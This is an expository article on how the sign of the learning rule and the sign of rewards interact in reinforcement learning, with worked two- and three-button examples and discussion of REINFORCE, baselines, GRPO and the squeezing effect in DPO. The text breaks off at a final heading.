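# The sign of the learning rule and the direction of optimisation in reinforcement learning

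## What the claim says and what it needs explained

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training computer programs by trial and error. The program acts, and the training process assigns a number called a reward to the behaviour or its outcome. A procedure called the learning rule then uses the reward to alter the program so that it acts a little differently. Researchers have used these methods to train programs to play backgammon and Go, control robots and answer questions in ordinary language.

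A reward in reinforcement learning is a number, and the number alone doesn't determine whether higher or lower is better. A score of 3 is usually good for a hole of golf but poor for a basketball player over a whole game, because the rules of each sport determine which direction is better. On one account, the direction in reinforcement learning depends on the sign, plus or minus, with which the learning rule turns rewards into changes to the program. On this account, it doesn't matter what the rewards mean or whether anyone thinks of them as prizes or penalties.

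### A program with two buttons

Suppose a program can press button A, which yields a reward of 3, or button B, which yields 1. Its policy is the function that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. This policy has one adjustable number, or parameter, written θ, whereas large neural networks have billions. The program presses A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and B with probability 1 − p. At θ = 0 the two buttons are equally likely, and raising θ makes A more likely.

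In longer tasks the quantity of interest is the return, the total reward over a run, often with later rewards counted at a discount. Three presses that yield 3, 1 and 3 have a return of 7, or of 6.33 if each reward counts nine-tenths as much as the one before it. To keep the arithmetic short, let the program press once per round, so that return and reward coincide. Its expected reward is then

J = 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p.

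The gradient is the rate at which J changes as θ changes (with many parameters, it is the list of such rates, one for each). Here it equals 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 at the start. The learning rate α is a positive number that sets the size of each step. The learning rule can now take either of two forms:

new θ = old θ + α × gradient, or new θ = old θ − α × gradient.

With α = 1, the first two updates go as follows.

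| Updates made | Chance of A, plus sign | Expected reward, plus sign | Chance of A, minus sign | Expected reward, minus sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 2.24 | 0.38 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 2.45 | 0.27 | 1.55 |

If the updates continue, the plus sign takes the program towards pressing A every time, and the minus sign takes it towards pressing B every time. Button A always yields 3 in both versions.

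In practice the sign is easy to lose track of, because most software for training neural networks lowers a number, called the loss. To raise expected reward, a programmer defines the loss as −J, and the software subtracts the gradient of the loss. The two minus signs cancel, but if the programmer forgets one of them, the program learns to press B.

### The claim and its limits

The claim is that, when the task, the form of the policy and the reward for each outcome are fixed, the sign of the learning rule determines whether training produces a maximiser or a minimiser. A rule that adds a small multiple of the gradient of expected return to the parameters makes higher-scoring behaviour more frequent on average, and a rule that subtracts the same multiple makes it less frequent.

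The reason is a line of calculus. Write g for the gradient and s for the sign, +1 or −1. For a small learning rate,

J(θ + sαg) ≈ J(θ) + sα‖g‖²,

where ‖g‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the gradient. That sum is never negative and α is positive, so only s can decide whether expected return rises or falls. In the two-button program the formula predicts a first change of 0.25 up or down, and the true change is about 0.245.

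Which button the agent learns to press depends on the payouts as well as the sign. If A yields 1 and B yields 3, the plus sign leads to B, just as the minus sign did with the original payouts. The claim is about what the sign does once the payouts are fixed.

The sign of the reward is separate from the sign of the learning rule. If we subtract 10 from both payouts, A yields −7 and B yields −9. Expected reward becomes −9 + 2p, its gradient is unchanged, and the plus sign still leads to A although every reward is now negative. Designers of maze tasks commonly assign −1 to every step before the exit, and a maximiser learns to leave quickly. Shifting the rewards does matter in a maze, however, because the program's behaviour determines how many rewards it collects. Adding 2 to each reward makes every step worth +1, and the same rule then favours staying inside.

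Reinforcement learning researchers maximise a reward by convention. In control engineering, the older discipline of steering machines and industrial processes, practitioners usually minimise a cost instead. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) includes a glossary relating the two fields' terms, which equates the reward of a stage with the opposite of its cost. The textbook treatment in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) includes a similar table.

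Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* that the translation is exact for a wide class of problems, those in which the costs a policy incurs at each step are combined linearly into one figure. Reversing the sign of every cost then reverses the sign of the combined figure, so a policy minimises combined cost if and only if it maximises combined reward. The class covers total, discounted and long-run average costs, along with their expected values.

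The translation can fail outside that class. Suppose an engineer wants to minimise the worst single cost on a route. One route has costs of 1 and 10, and another has costs of 4 and 4. The engineer chooses the second route, because its worst cost is 4 rather than 10. If the engineer reverses the signs and maximises the largest number, the choice changes to the first route, because −1 is greater than −4.

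Georgiev and colleagues' theorem shows that flipping both the sign of the numbers and the direction of optimisation leaves the best policies unchanged. The claim about learning rules concerns flipping only one of them, which can leave a problem with no best policy. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard control problem in which the cost grows with the square of the distance from a target state and the square of the control effort. The lowest possible cost is zero, reached by resting at the target. The cost has no maximum, because more effort always increases it, so a program that maximised it would push the machine ever harder and never arrive at a best policy.

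The claim has no single source. It draws on the cost–reward convention just described and on the mathematics of policy-gradient methods, which change a policy's parameters along an estimate of the gradient. It also draws on writing about AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend, especially essays such as Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target*. That essay treats reward as something that changes an agent and is not, in general, the agent's goal.

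### What "direction" refers to

The word can refer to a parameter, to behaviour or to an agent's aims, and the sign of the learning rule bears differently on each.

A parameter's direction is close to meaningless taken alone. Rewrite the two-button program so that the chance of pressing A is 1/(1 + e^θ). The plus sign now moves θ from 0 to −0.5, where before it moved θ to +0.5, and the chance of pressing A still rises to 0.62. The parameter fell and the program learned exactly the same thing. Such relabelling changes the names or signs of internal quantities and leaves every press of a button as it was. (How far it can go, down to the bit in which a computer stores a number's sign, is a question about machines as well as programs.)

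The claim is strongest for behaviour, since an observer can count button presses without opening the program. With the rewards fixed, the sign of the learning rule determines which outcomes become more frequent during training. But "higher-scoring" means higher-scoring by the return, which may not match what the designer intended. Georgiev and colleagues give the example of a corridor with positions 0 to 5 and the goal at 5, where a step taken from position x costs x + 1. Walking from 0 to the goal costs 15 in total, while staying at 0 costs 1 per step for ever, so a program that minimises total cost walks to the goal. If each step's cost instead counts nine-tenths as much as the one before, staying costs 10 and walking costs about 11.4. A program that minimises this discounted cost never reaches the goal, even though its designer got the sign right, because it never leaves position 0.

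The sign of the learning rule does not determine what a trained agent pursues. *Models Don't "Get Reward"* describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues with the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand side of the level, and the agent earned reward for reaching it. When the experimenters moved the coin to the left, the agent still headed right. Training had favoured "move towards the coin" and "move right" equally, because both had always led to the same reward. A minus sign would have discouraged both, so neither choice of sign could have taught the agent one rather than the other.

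The question hardly arises in the two-button program, because a single probability can hardly be called an aim. It becomes important for agents that meet situations unlike those in their training, but the field's vocabulary is ambiguous. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out that reinforcement learning researchers use "goal" both for maximising return and for concrete accomplishments such as grasping a spoon.

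### The ordinary reading

Most introductions to the subject instead describe reward as a measure of how good or bad an event is, and say that the agent's job is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) quotes the standard textbook, by Sutton and Barto, which says that the agent need not reach the maximum but is "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives".

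This reading rests on Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling and colleagues, 2022) works out what goals must be like for this to hold, treating a goal as an order of preference over outcomes. As Abel and colleagues summarise the result, a reward that depends only on the current step can capture such an order if and only if the order satisfies five axioms. Four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and the fifth concerns timing. The first four require that any two options be comparable, that preferences not run in circles, that adding the same third possibility to two gambles not reverse the preference between them, and that no outcome be so good or so bad that no gamble can balance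 it.

Abel and colleagues doubt that every goal meets these conditions. Someone may have no common measure for comparing a walk on the beach with a breakfast, which the first axiom rules out. The condition on gambles excludes some ordinary attitudes to risk.

That dispute is about whether one number can express a goal, and it doesn't affect the question of sign. The word "maximising" in the hypothesis gives the numbers a direction they don't otherwise have. Georgiev and colleagues prove an equivalence which implies that a version about minimising an expected total cost would cover exactly the same goals.

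Still, the ordinary reading gets much right. The designer chooses both the rewards and the sign. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the reward function as something the user defines to encourage a desired behaviour, and a designer who assigns 3 to button A normally knows that the learning rule will add the gradient. Given that knowledge, assigning the 3 does express a judgement that A is better. The convention of adding the gradient is so widespread that anyone who reads a table of rewards can usually predict which behaviour will become frequent. Georgiev and colleagues want designers to replace invented incentives with numbers that have a physical meaning, such as time, energy or money. This would make the numbers more informative, but the sign would still matter, because a designer would want to minimise the joules a robot drains from its battery and maximise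 the joules a generator produces.

The ordinary reading conflates two roles that a reward might have. It might provide the signal that updates an agent, and it might also be what the agent tries to achieve. In standard theory, the same number has both roles. *Evidentialism about Reward* (De Font-Reaulx, 2026), which asks what reward corresponds to in natural minds, argues that the roles are separate there. On this account, a reward signal is evidence about value in roughly the way that a signal from the retina is evidence about distance. The signal changes the mind's estimate, but it isn't what the estimate is about. The distinction is usable without accepting that theory of minds. The sign of the learning rule belongs to the updating role, and a program can go through every update in the two-button table without representing reward, let alone trying to get more of it.

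## How a reward number becomes a signed update

The two-button program climbed its gradient using the formula J = 1 + 2p, which combines the rewards from both buttons. A program that learns by trial and error has no such formula, because pressing button A reveals only A's reward. In 1992 Ronald Williams published REINFORCE, a learning rule that needs only the action taken and the reward that followed. The rule has so few parts that the effect of each sign is easy to follow.

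### The REINFORCE update

Write π(a) for the probability that the policy gives to action a, and R(a) for the reward that follows. Expected reward is the average of the rewards, weighted by how often the program takes each action:

J = Σ π(a) R(a).

A change in the parameters alters the probabilities and leaves the payouts alone, so the gradient of J is Σ R(a) ∇π(a), where ∇ means "the gradient of". A learner can't use this sum directly, because it runs over every action, including those the program hasn't tried. The way out is an identity from elementary calculus. The gradient of a logarithm equals the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so ∇π(a) = π(a) ∇log π(a), and therefore

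∇J = Σ π(a) R(a) ∇log π(a).

Each term now carries the weight π(a), which turns the sum into an average over the actions the program takes anyway. The program can take one action, multiply its reward by the gradient of its log-probability, and obtain an estimate of ∇J that is correct on average. That gives the REINFORCE update:

change in θ = α × R(a) × ∇log π(a).

The last factor is a vector in parameter space that always points in a direction that makes the action just taken more likely. The learning rate α is positive, so it changes only the vector's length. The reward also scales the vector, and a negative reward reverses its direction.

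The same rule applies to runs of many actions. The log-probability of a whole run is the sum of the log-probabilities of the program's actions, plus terms for how the surroundings responded. Those terms don't depend on θ, so they drop out of the gradient, and the program needs no model of its surroundings. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) notes that convergence proofs for methods of this kind hold even when the program observes only part of its situation. It also identifies their main practical problem as the variance of the gradient estimate, which is how widely single estimates scatter around the true gradient.

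A language model writes its response in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the response gets a single score at the end, an engineer can treat the whole response as one action or treat each token as a separate action that receives that score. Both choices give the same REINFORCE update, because the log-probability of the response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

For a numerical case, give the two-button program two parameters, z_A and z_B, called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

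π(A) = e^(z_A) / (e^(z_A) + e^(z_B)), and π(B) = 1 − π(A).

The probabilities of pressing A and B depend only on the difference between the logits, z_A and z_B. When the program presses A, the gradient of log π(A) is 1 − π(A) with respect to z_A and −π(B) with respect to z_B. If the two probabilities start out equal, these gradients are +0.5 and −0.5. As before, A gives a reward of 3 and B gives 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. Pressing A raises z_A by 0.15 and lowers z_B by 0.15. Pressing B raises z_B by 0.05 and lowers z_A by 0.05. Each press is equally likely, so the expected change is (0.15 − 0.05)/2 = +0.05 for z_A and −0.05 for z_B. Applying that expected change raises the chance of pressing A from 0.5 to about 0.525.

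### Reversing one sign or both

Put the sign of the learning rule, s, back into the update:

change in θ = s × α × R(a) × ∇log π(a).

The update depends on the reward and the learning rule's sign only through their product, so negating one of them reverses every update, and negating both leaves the updates unchanged. The table shows one expected step, starting from equal probabilities.

| Reward for A | Reward for B | Sign of the rule | Expected change in A's logit | Expected change in B's logit | Chance of A afterwards |
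|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | + | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0.525 |
| −3 | −1 | − | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0.525 |
| −3 | −1 | + | −0.05 | +0.05 | 0.475 |
| 3 | 1 | − | −0.05 | +0.05 | 0.475 |
| −7 | −9 | + | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0.525 |
| −7 | −9 | − | −0.05 | +0.05 | 0.475 |

The first two rows match at every step, not just on average. Consider two copies of the program, one using the original rewards with a plus sign and the other using reversed rewards with a minus sign. If both draw the same random numbers, they press the same buttons in the same order and have the same parameters after every press. Someone who saw only the presses and the parameters could not tell which copy had the reversed rewards. For REINFORCE, then, "maximises reward" describes how the sign of the rewards is paired with the sign of the update, and reversing both does not change what the program does or learns.

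The symmetry requires reversing the entire number that multiplies the gradient, which is easy to get wrong in larger systems. The online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a common arrangement for training chat models. A separate network, the reward model, scores each response, and the training process combines the score with a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting model. If an engineer reverses the score and the sign of the rule but forgets the penalty, the two reversals cancel for the score. The change to the rule still reverses the penalty, which becomes a bonus, so training encourages the drift that the penalty was meant to restrain.

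Software that minimises a loss, L, brings in a minus sign of its own, because it computes

new θ = old θ − α × ∇L.

To implement REINFORCE in software that minimises a loss, a programmer writes the loss as L = −R(a) log π(a). Its gradient is −R(a) ∇log π(a). Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of this gradient, so the parameters move along R(a) ∇log π(a), as REINFORCE requires. Extra minus signs between the reward and the parameters reverse learning if their number is odd and cancel out if it is even.

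The loss in this construction is designed to produce the right gradient, and its value is a poor guide to how well the program is doing. With rewards of −7 and −9 and equal probabilities, the average loss is about −5.5. Once the program presses A every time, the loss is 0. The loss, which the software is meant to minimise, has therefore risen even though the program has learned what its designer wanted. This happens because the loss depends on the program's probabilities both through the logarithm and through which actions are sampled, but the software follows the gradient only through the logarithm.

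### Where zero lies

In the last two rows of the table, both rewards are 10 lower, which again leaves the expected update unchanged because probabilities add up to 1. Adding a constant c to every reward adds c Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) to the gradient. This equals c Σ ∇π(a), or c times the gradient of 1, which is zero. Niekum and Stone, in their course slides *Gradient Bandits*, give the same reason for why one may subtract a reference value, the baseline, from the reward.

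The baseline must not depend on which action the program took. If pressing A returns 3 and pressing B returns 1, a baseline of 3 after A and 1 after B would make every update zero, and the program would learn nothing. The learning rule subtracts the baseline from the return only once, whereas the shift that kept a maze program inside the maze applied at every step.

Without a baseline, the sign of the reward determines whether a single update makes the chosen action more or less likely. If button A gives a reward of 3 and button B gives 1, pressing B still makes B more likely, because its reward is positive. The program learns to prefer A only because pressing A produces a larger increase. With rewards of −7 and −9, every press makes the button just pressed less likely, and the program comes to prefer A because pressing A produces a smaller decrease. Subtracting a baseline of 2 turns the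 rewards of 3 and 1 into +1 and −1. Pressing A then makes A more likely, and pressing B makes B less likely, which also makes A more likely.

| Numbers used in the update | Chance of A after pressing A | Chance of A after pressing B | Average change in A's logit | Standard deviation of that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 0.574 | 0.475 | +0.05 | 0.10 |
| −7 and −9 | 0.332 | 0.711 | +0.05 | 0.40 |
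| +1 and −1 (baseline 2) | 0.525 | 0.525 | +0.05 | 0 |

The learning rule has a plus sign in all three rows, and the direction of optimisation is the same, but the signs of the individual updates differ. In the middle row, a single press of the better button produces a negative update, which does not mean that training is running backwards.

The shift slows learning. The program has to average over about four presses in the top row, and about 64 in the middle row, before the scatter shrinks to the size of the average change. In this example the scatter is proportional to the average reward's distance from zero, so the variance is proportional to the square of that distance.

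In this small program, any baseline between 1 and 3 makes both kinds of press push towards A. The average reward isn't always the baseline that removes the most scatter. Suppose the program already presses A nine times in ten, so its average reward is 2.8. With that as the baseline, a press of A contributes 0.02 to the gradient for A's logit, and a rare press of B contributes 1.62. With a baseline of 1.2, both contribute 0.18, which is also the average contribution under the first baseline. The best constant baseline is an average of the rewards, each weighted by the squared length of its action's gradient. Rare actions have long gradients, so this baseline is closer than the average reward to the reward of the rarely pressed button.

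### Advantages and groups

The advantage is the reward minus the baseline, which measures how much better or worse a behaviour scored than the baseline. A single baseline works badly in a task with many situations, because a score of 5 may be poor in an easy situation and excellent in a hard one. Many systems therefore train a second network to predict the total future reward from each situation, and use this prediction, called a value estimate, as the baseline. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, early chat models relied on a method of this type called PPO, and researchers later turned to simpler relatives of REINFORCE, partly because they don't need a second network in memory.

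Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, takes its baseline from the program's own attempts. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the average reward of the group becomes the baseline. In its usual form the method then divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage of response i = (R_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, and a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one attempt succeeds, the mean reward is 0.125. Subtracting the mean gives the success an advantage of +0.875 and each failure an advantage of −0.125. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.33, changes these to +2.65 and −0.38. The update therefore pushes down the probability of seven of the eight responses, even though the checker gave no negative rewards. The advantages would be the same if the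 checker had given −9 for a correct answer and −10 for a wrong one.

A group's average reward includes the response being judged, so the baseline depends partly on the action, which the usual rule for baselines forbids. Without division by the standard deviation, this overlap only shrinks the expected update, to seven-eighths of its proper size in a group of eight, and leaves its direction unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation can't reverse a sign either, since it is positive, but it changes how much different prompts count. A group in which every attempt fails contributes nothing, because its rewards are all equal and every advantage is zero.

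Sana, Piovesan and colleagues (2026), in *HPO*, worked out how often each sign appears when success is rare. Let p be the chance that one response succeeds and N the number of responses in a group. A response has a positive advantage if it succeeds and at least one other fails, and a negative advantage if it fails and at least one other succeeds. The probabilities are

P(positive) = p (1 − p^(N−1)), and P(negative) = (1 − p) (1 − (1 − p)^(N−1)).

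With p = 1/8 and N = 8, there are about 4.25 negative advantages for every positive one. This ratio is below the seven failures per success because groups without any success have no negative advantages. It rises towards N − 1, which is seven here, as p falls towards zero, and it is exactly one at p = 1/2.

Sana and colleagues argue that so many negative updates can suppress partly useful reasoning, and they propose multiplying negative advantages by a weight w between 0 and 1. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to diagnose faults in mobile networks, using eight responses per prompt. Their method reached a reward of 0.72 with w = 1. With w = 0, which removes the negative advantages, the reward was 0.71 and responses shrank to an average of 16 tokens. With w = 0.6, the reward was 0.83 and responses averaged about 650 tokens. A variant that set w from the balance of signs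 in each batch reached 0.84, compared with 0.73 for ordinary GRPO.

The measured gain is large, but the count of signs is a doubtful explanation of it. With one success in eight, the single positive advantage is as large as the seven negative ones combined, and the success contributes most of the average step. When the reward is either 1 or 0, making successes more likely also makes failures less likely, so on average both kinds of update push the parameters in the same direction. If the baseline is fixed at p, the probability of success, the REINFORCE formula gives successes a share of 1 − p of the average step and failures a share of p. At p = 1/8, the successes supply seven-eighths of the step because the gradients of the many failures largely cancel one another.

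Lowering w therefore shortens the average step for a single prompt but can't reverse it. The step's length is multiplied by (1 − p) + wp, so easy prompts are affected more than hard ones. At w = 0.6, the step keeps 95% of its length when one response in eight succeeds, and 64% when nine in ten do. Some of the benefit may come from this shift towards hard prompts, and some from scatter around the average step or from the limits that PPO-style methods place on the size of each update. Sana and colleagues describe their rule for setting the weight as a heuristic and don't claim that it measures the true balance of the gradients.

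They also changed how the method treats length. Ordinary GRPO divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. Each token in a correct 100-token answer is therefore reinforced four times as strongly as each token in a correct 400-token answer, and each token in a long wrong answer is penalised less than each token in a short one. Every response's contribution has the correct sign, but the policy still becomes biased towards short correct answers and long incorrect ones.

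A group baseline can also produce a sign that a designer finds clearly wrong. In *GDEPO*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) train models to write mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and they also want the proofs to have other qualities, such as brevity. Suppose a correct proof earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and any short proof earns 3 more. In a group of four, a long correct proof scores 1 and three short wrong proofs score 2 each. The mean is 1.75, so the only correct proof has an advantage of −0.75, and the update makes it less likely.

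Yan and colleagues instead take the sign of the advantage from the proof checker alone and let the other rewards affect only its size. Whether the original sign was wrong depends on what one takes the reward to be. Under the total reward that the designer specified, the long correct proof was below average, so its negative advantage was correct. The change in effect gives up maximising that total, which is right if brevity should never make up for an error. Their method performed much better than the methods it was compared with on a hard set of competition problems, but it also resampled failed problems and gave extra training steps to difficult ones, so the improvement doesn't measure the effect of changing the sign.

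### Whether positive and negative rewards differ in kind

If adding the same constant to every reward leaves the expected update unchanged, a reward of −7 is not intrinsically bad. People, however, experience pain and pleasure as very different. *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a collection of brief posts on the Alignment Forum, considers whether positive and negative motivation are distinct. According to Ngo, the distinction means little if goals are reward functions, because it depends on where one puts the zero, but it becomes sharp if goals are models of the world, which can depict something to move towards or something to move away from. Theories on which the brain acts to make the world match its predictions treat goals in this second way.

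One commenter replied that rewards allow the same reading. A learner that moves towards everything, but towards X more than the rest, will end up doing more X because total probability is fixed. Shifting all the rewards by the same amount changes only the variance of the updates, which grows with the square of the distance from a good zero point. The commenter suggested that evolution gave people a fixed baseline suited to ancestral conditions, and that the felt difference between good and bad comes from that baseline.

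The first half of this reply is the arithmetic of the two-button table, and it is right about averages. But the commenter's proof sketch wrongly assumes that any shift away from an average of zero adds variance. The program that presses A nine times in ten is a counterexample, because moving its baseline from the average of 2.8 down to 1.2 removes the scatter. The claim about the square still holds for large shifts. The suggestion about evolution is a guess, and nobody in the exchange offered a test of it.

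A sceptical reply challenged the use of averages. An agent that experiences only a tiny part of a very large world must generalise from a few samples, and a shift might then ruin its learning. Results that rely on trying nearly everything would be true but of little use. The defender of the shift answered that people's zero points do seem to move with mild depression or mild mania, and that these people still learn, only more slowly.

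Research on baselines gives the sceptic some support. In *Beyond Variance Reduction*, Chung and colleagues (2021) argue that a baseline affects learning in more ways than through variance, which the standard view treats as its only effect. They studied bandits, tasks with a single repeated choice like the two buttons, and proved that the amount of noise and the curvature of the objective can't fully explain how learning unfolds. The choice of baseline "can determine whether an algorithm converges". Their experiments extended the finding to tasks with several situations.

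The two buttons show how an average can mislead. One method that Chung and colleagues analyse, the natural policy gradient, rescales each step to allow for how strongly the parameters affect the probabilities. For softmax logits, it adds α × (R − baseline)/π(a) to the logit of the action taken. Suppose A gives a reward of 3 and B a reward of 1, with no baseline, a learning rate of 1 and equal probabilities at the start. If the program presses B first, B's logit rises by 2 and its probability rises to 0.88. A second press of B raises the probability to 0.96. Each further press of B adds at least 1 to its logit and shrinks the chance of trying A by a factor of more than e. Multiplying the probabilities along this path gives a 41% chance that the program presses B for ever and never discovers A's reward.

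With a baseline of 2, this can't happen. Pressing B lowers B's logit and pressing A raises A's, so every update favours A. The baseline doesn't change the expected update at any given set of probabilities, but the runs end differently because the program can't average over presses it never makes. Without a baseline, a smaller learning rate reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. At 0.1, the chance that the program presses B for ever from the start is roughly 0.2%.

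Plain REINFORCE does not get stuck in this way. Its steps shrink as B becomes nearly certain, and the chance of pressing A then falls so slowly that the program is bound to press A again eventually, though the wait may be very long. So the claim that shifting the rewards affects only variance holds for a single expected update but may not hold over a whole course of training. The sign of the learning rule still determines the direction of the average update, but whether a particular run follows that average can depend on the zero point.

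Other replies in the thread looked for a difference that would remain wherever zero was set. One used the analogy of steering a person with beacons. In a corridor, two repelling beacons can trap a person between them almost as well as one attracting beacon can. In an open field, a single attracting beacon still works, but repelling beacons only drive the person away in some direction. The two-button program is like the corridor, because choosing B less often means choosing A more often. With thousands of possible actions, a negative update makes one action less likely, but which others become more likely depends on how the policy is built.

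Another commenter brought up the decision theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which zero does have a meaning. In this theory, the desirability of a proposition is the value of learning that it is true, so a proposition that is already certain has a desirability of zero. It follows that the desirability of "not X" is −P(X)/P(not X) times that of X. For example, winning a lottery is very good news, but losing is only slightly bad news because one expected it. GRPO's centred advantages obey the same formula. With one success in eight, the odds of success are 1 to 7, so each failure's advantage is −1/7 of the success's 0.875, or −0.125. Subtracting the average reward therefore makes the score something like news, and an advantage of zero means that the result matched the average expectation. Zero loses this meaning if the program uses the raw rewards, because they aren't compared with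 the average.

Another reply began with the movement of the worm *C. elegans*, which keeps going when things are going well and turns in a random new direction when they are going badly. The commenter argued that human feelings of good and bad descend from this signal. A person acts on an appealing idea, while an unappealing one gives way to another more or less at random. In this account, positive and negative signals lead to different operations, because continuing is not the same as choosing again.

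This point is about choosing actions, whereas the shift argument is about updating a policy, and both can be correct. Adding 10 to every reward in REINFORCE leaves the expected update unchanged, but if 10 is added to the worm's signal without changing its threshold, the worm may never turn again. The commenter described the threshold as something like an estimate of a new random plan's value, which makes it a baseline that the worm uses while acting. Even so, neither of the worm's two responses has to go with a particular sign. If the signs of the signal and threshold were flipped and the two responses swapped, the worm would move exactly as before.

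## When a behaviour moves against the sign of its update

For a small step, the sign of an individual update settles whether the action just taken becomes more or less likely. Other actions move too, because probabilities add up to one and because the same parameters produce many behaviours. If the program takes action a with advantage A(a), the log-probability of any action b changes by approximately

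s × α × A(a) × K(b, a), where K(b, a) = ∇log π(b) · ∇log π(a).

K(b, a) measures the overlap between two gradients by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. This overlap can't be negative for the action just taken, because it is then a sum of squares, but it can have either sign for any other action. The sign of the update alone therefore doesn't determine whether another action becomes more or less likely.

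### Three buttons

With a third button added, the softmax program presses A, B and C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. It presses C and receives an advantage of −1. With a learning rate of 1, the logits of A, B and C change by +0.7, +0.2 and −0.9. The chance of pressing C falls to 0.024 and the chance of pressing A rises to 0.832. The chance of pressing B falls to 0.144, even though B was not penalised and its logit rose.

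B's probability falls because softmax probabilities depend on the differences between logits. B's logit rose by 0.2, but A's rose by 0.7. The table lists the same program's probabilities after other single updates.

| Update | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| C, advantage −1 | 0.832 | 0.144 | 0.024 |
| C, advantage +1 | 0.459 | 0.216 | 0.325 |
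| B, advantage −1 | 0.876 | 0.056 | 0.069 |
| A, advantage −1 | 0.594 | 0.280 | 0.127 |

For small steps, penalising action c makes another action b more likely only if π(b) + π(c) is greater than the sum of all the squared probabilities, which is 0.54 here. B and C together have only 0.3, so penalising either one makes the other less likely. This condition doesn't depend on the learning rate, so B still becomes less likely when C is penalised with smaller steps. A reward has the opposite effect, so rewarding C makes B slightly more likely.

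Penalising the common button A spreads probability over the other buttons, while penalising a rare button concentrates it on A. If every press received the same penalty, these effects would cancel on average, as they do whenever all the rewards change by the same amount. They don't cancel when someone else chooses which actions to penalise.

Even the exact expected update can make the best action less likely while raising the average reward. Suppose button A succeeds 95% of the time, B always and C never, with a reward of 1 for success. One expected REINFORCE step raises the expected reward from 0.865 to 0.876, as its plus sign implies. The step makes A more likely and C less likely, but it also lowers the probability of B, the best button, from 0.200 to 0.198. B has a larger advantage than A, but the program presses it less often, so B's logit rises by less. B eventually becomes the most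 likely action, because A's expected reward falls below the average once C has nearly vanished.

### The squeezing effect

Language models often learn from answers they did not write. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on prompts that each come with a preferred answer and a rejected one. It widens the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, relative to the same gap in a frozen copy of the model. This gap can widen even when both answers become less likely. For example, if the preferred answer's probability falls from 0.20 to 0.10 and the rejected answer's falls from 0.10 to 0.01, the ratio between them grows from 2 to 10.

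By 2024 several groups had seen the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected answers fall in practice. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, investigated where the lost probability went. They trained models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the log-probabilities of many other responses, including rephrasings of both answers and random sentences. All of these responses became less likely during DPO.

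The probability had gone to tokens the model already favoured. Ren and Sutherland added up the log-probabilities of the model's most likely next token at each position in the preferred answer. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Ordinary training on the preferred answers had raised their log-probability by less, from −130 to −90.

"Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning" describes this as the squeezing effect and proves its core for a softmax over any number of options. A penalty always lowers the probability of the option it falls on and raises that of the most likely other option. The effect on the rest depends on the starting probabilities. In a simulation with 50 options that started out about equal, a penalty on one spread probability evenly over the others. When the penalised option instead had a probability of about 0.00001, the leading option gained and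 all the others lost, including some that had been fairly likely. Rejected answers from a fixed dataset are often this improbable, but a model that samples its own answers rarely produces such answers.

Their remedy was to train the model on both the rejected and the preferred answers before DPO, so that the penalties would fall on likelier text. Before DPO, this made the model slightly worse than the standard version, winning 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% according to one AI judge and 60% according to another. The result fits the explanation, though the extra training may have helped in other ways.

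The calculation above penalises one option alone, but DPO pairs each penalty with a reward. If both apply at the same point in a text and every token has its own logit, the side effects cancel exactly. Preferring B to C in the three-button program raises B's logit by 1, lowers C's by 1 and leaves A's unchanged, so B's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.42. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that squeezing persists in DPO, contrary to this prediction. It attributes this to the two answers soon diverging, so that their later tokens follow different text and the side effects no longer cancel. Rewards then spread over many directions, while penalties accumulate in the model's dominant ones.

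*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds the squeezing effect in models that handle images and text, and attributes it to oversized gradients from rejected answers that the model could already identify as bad. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that early in DPO, the preferred answers move the model towards its final state and the rejected answers move it away, and that these roles later reverse. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats each rejected answer as an ordinary training example with a negative learning rate, which makes a penalty on a single sample the same as a reversed learning rule, and this simple model reproduces the squeezing.

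### Preferred answers that become less likely

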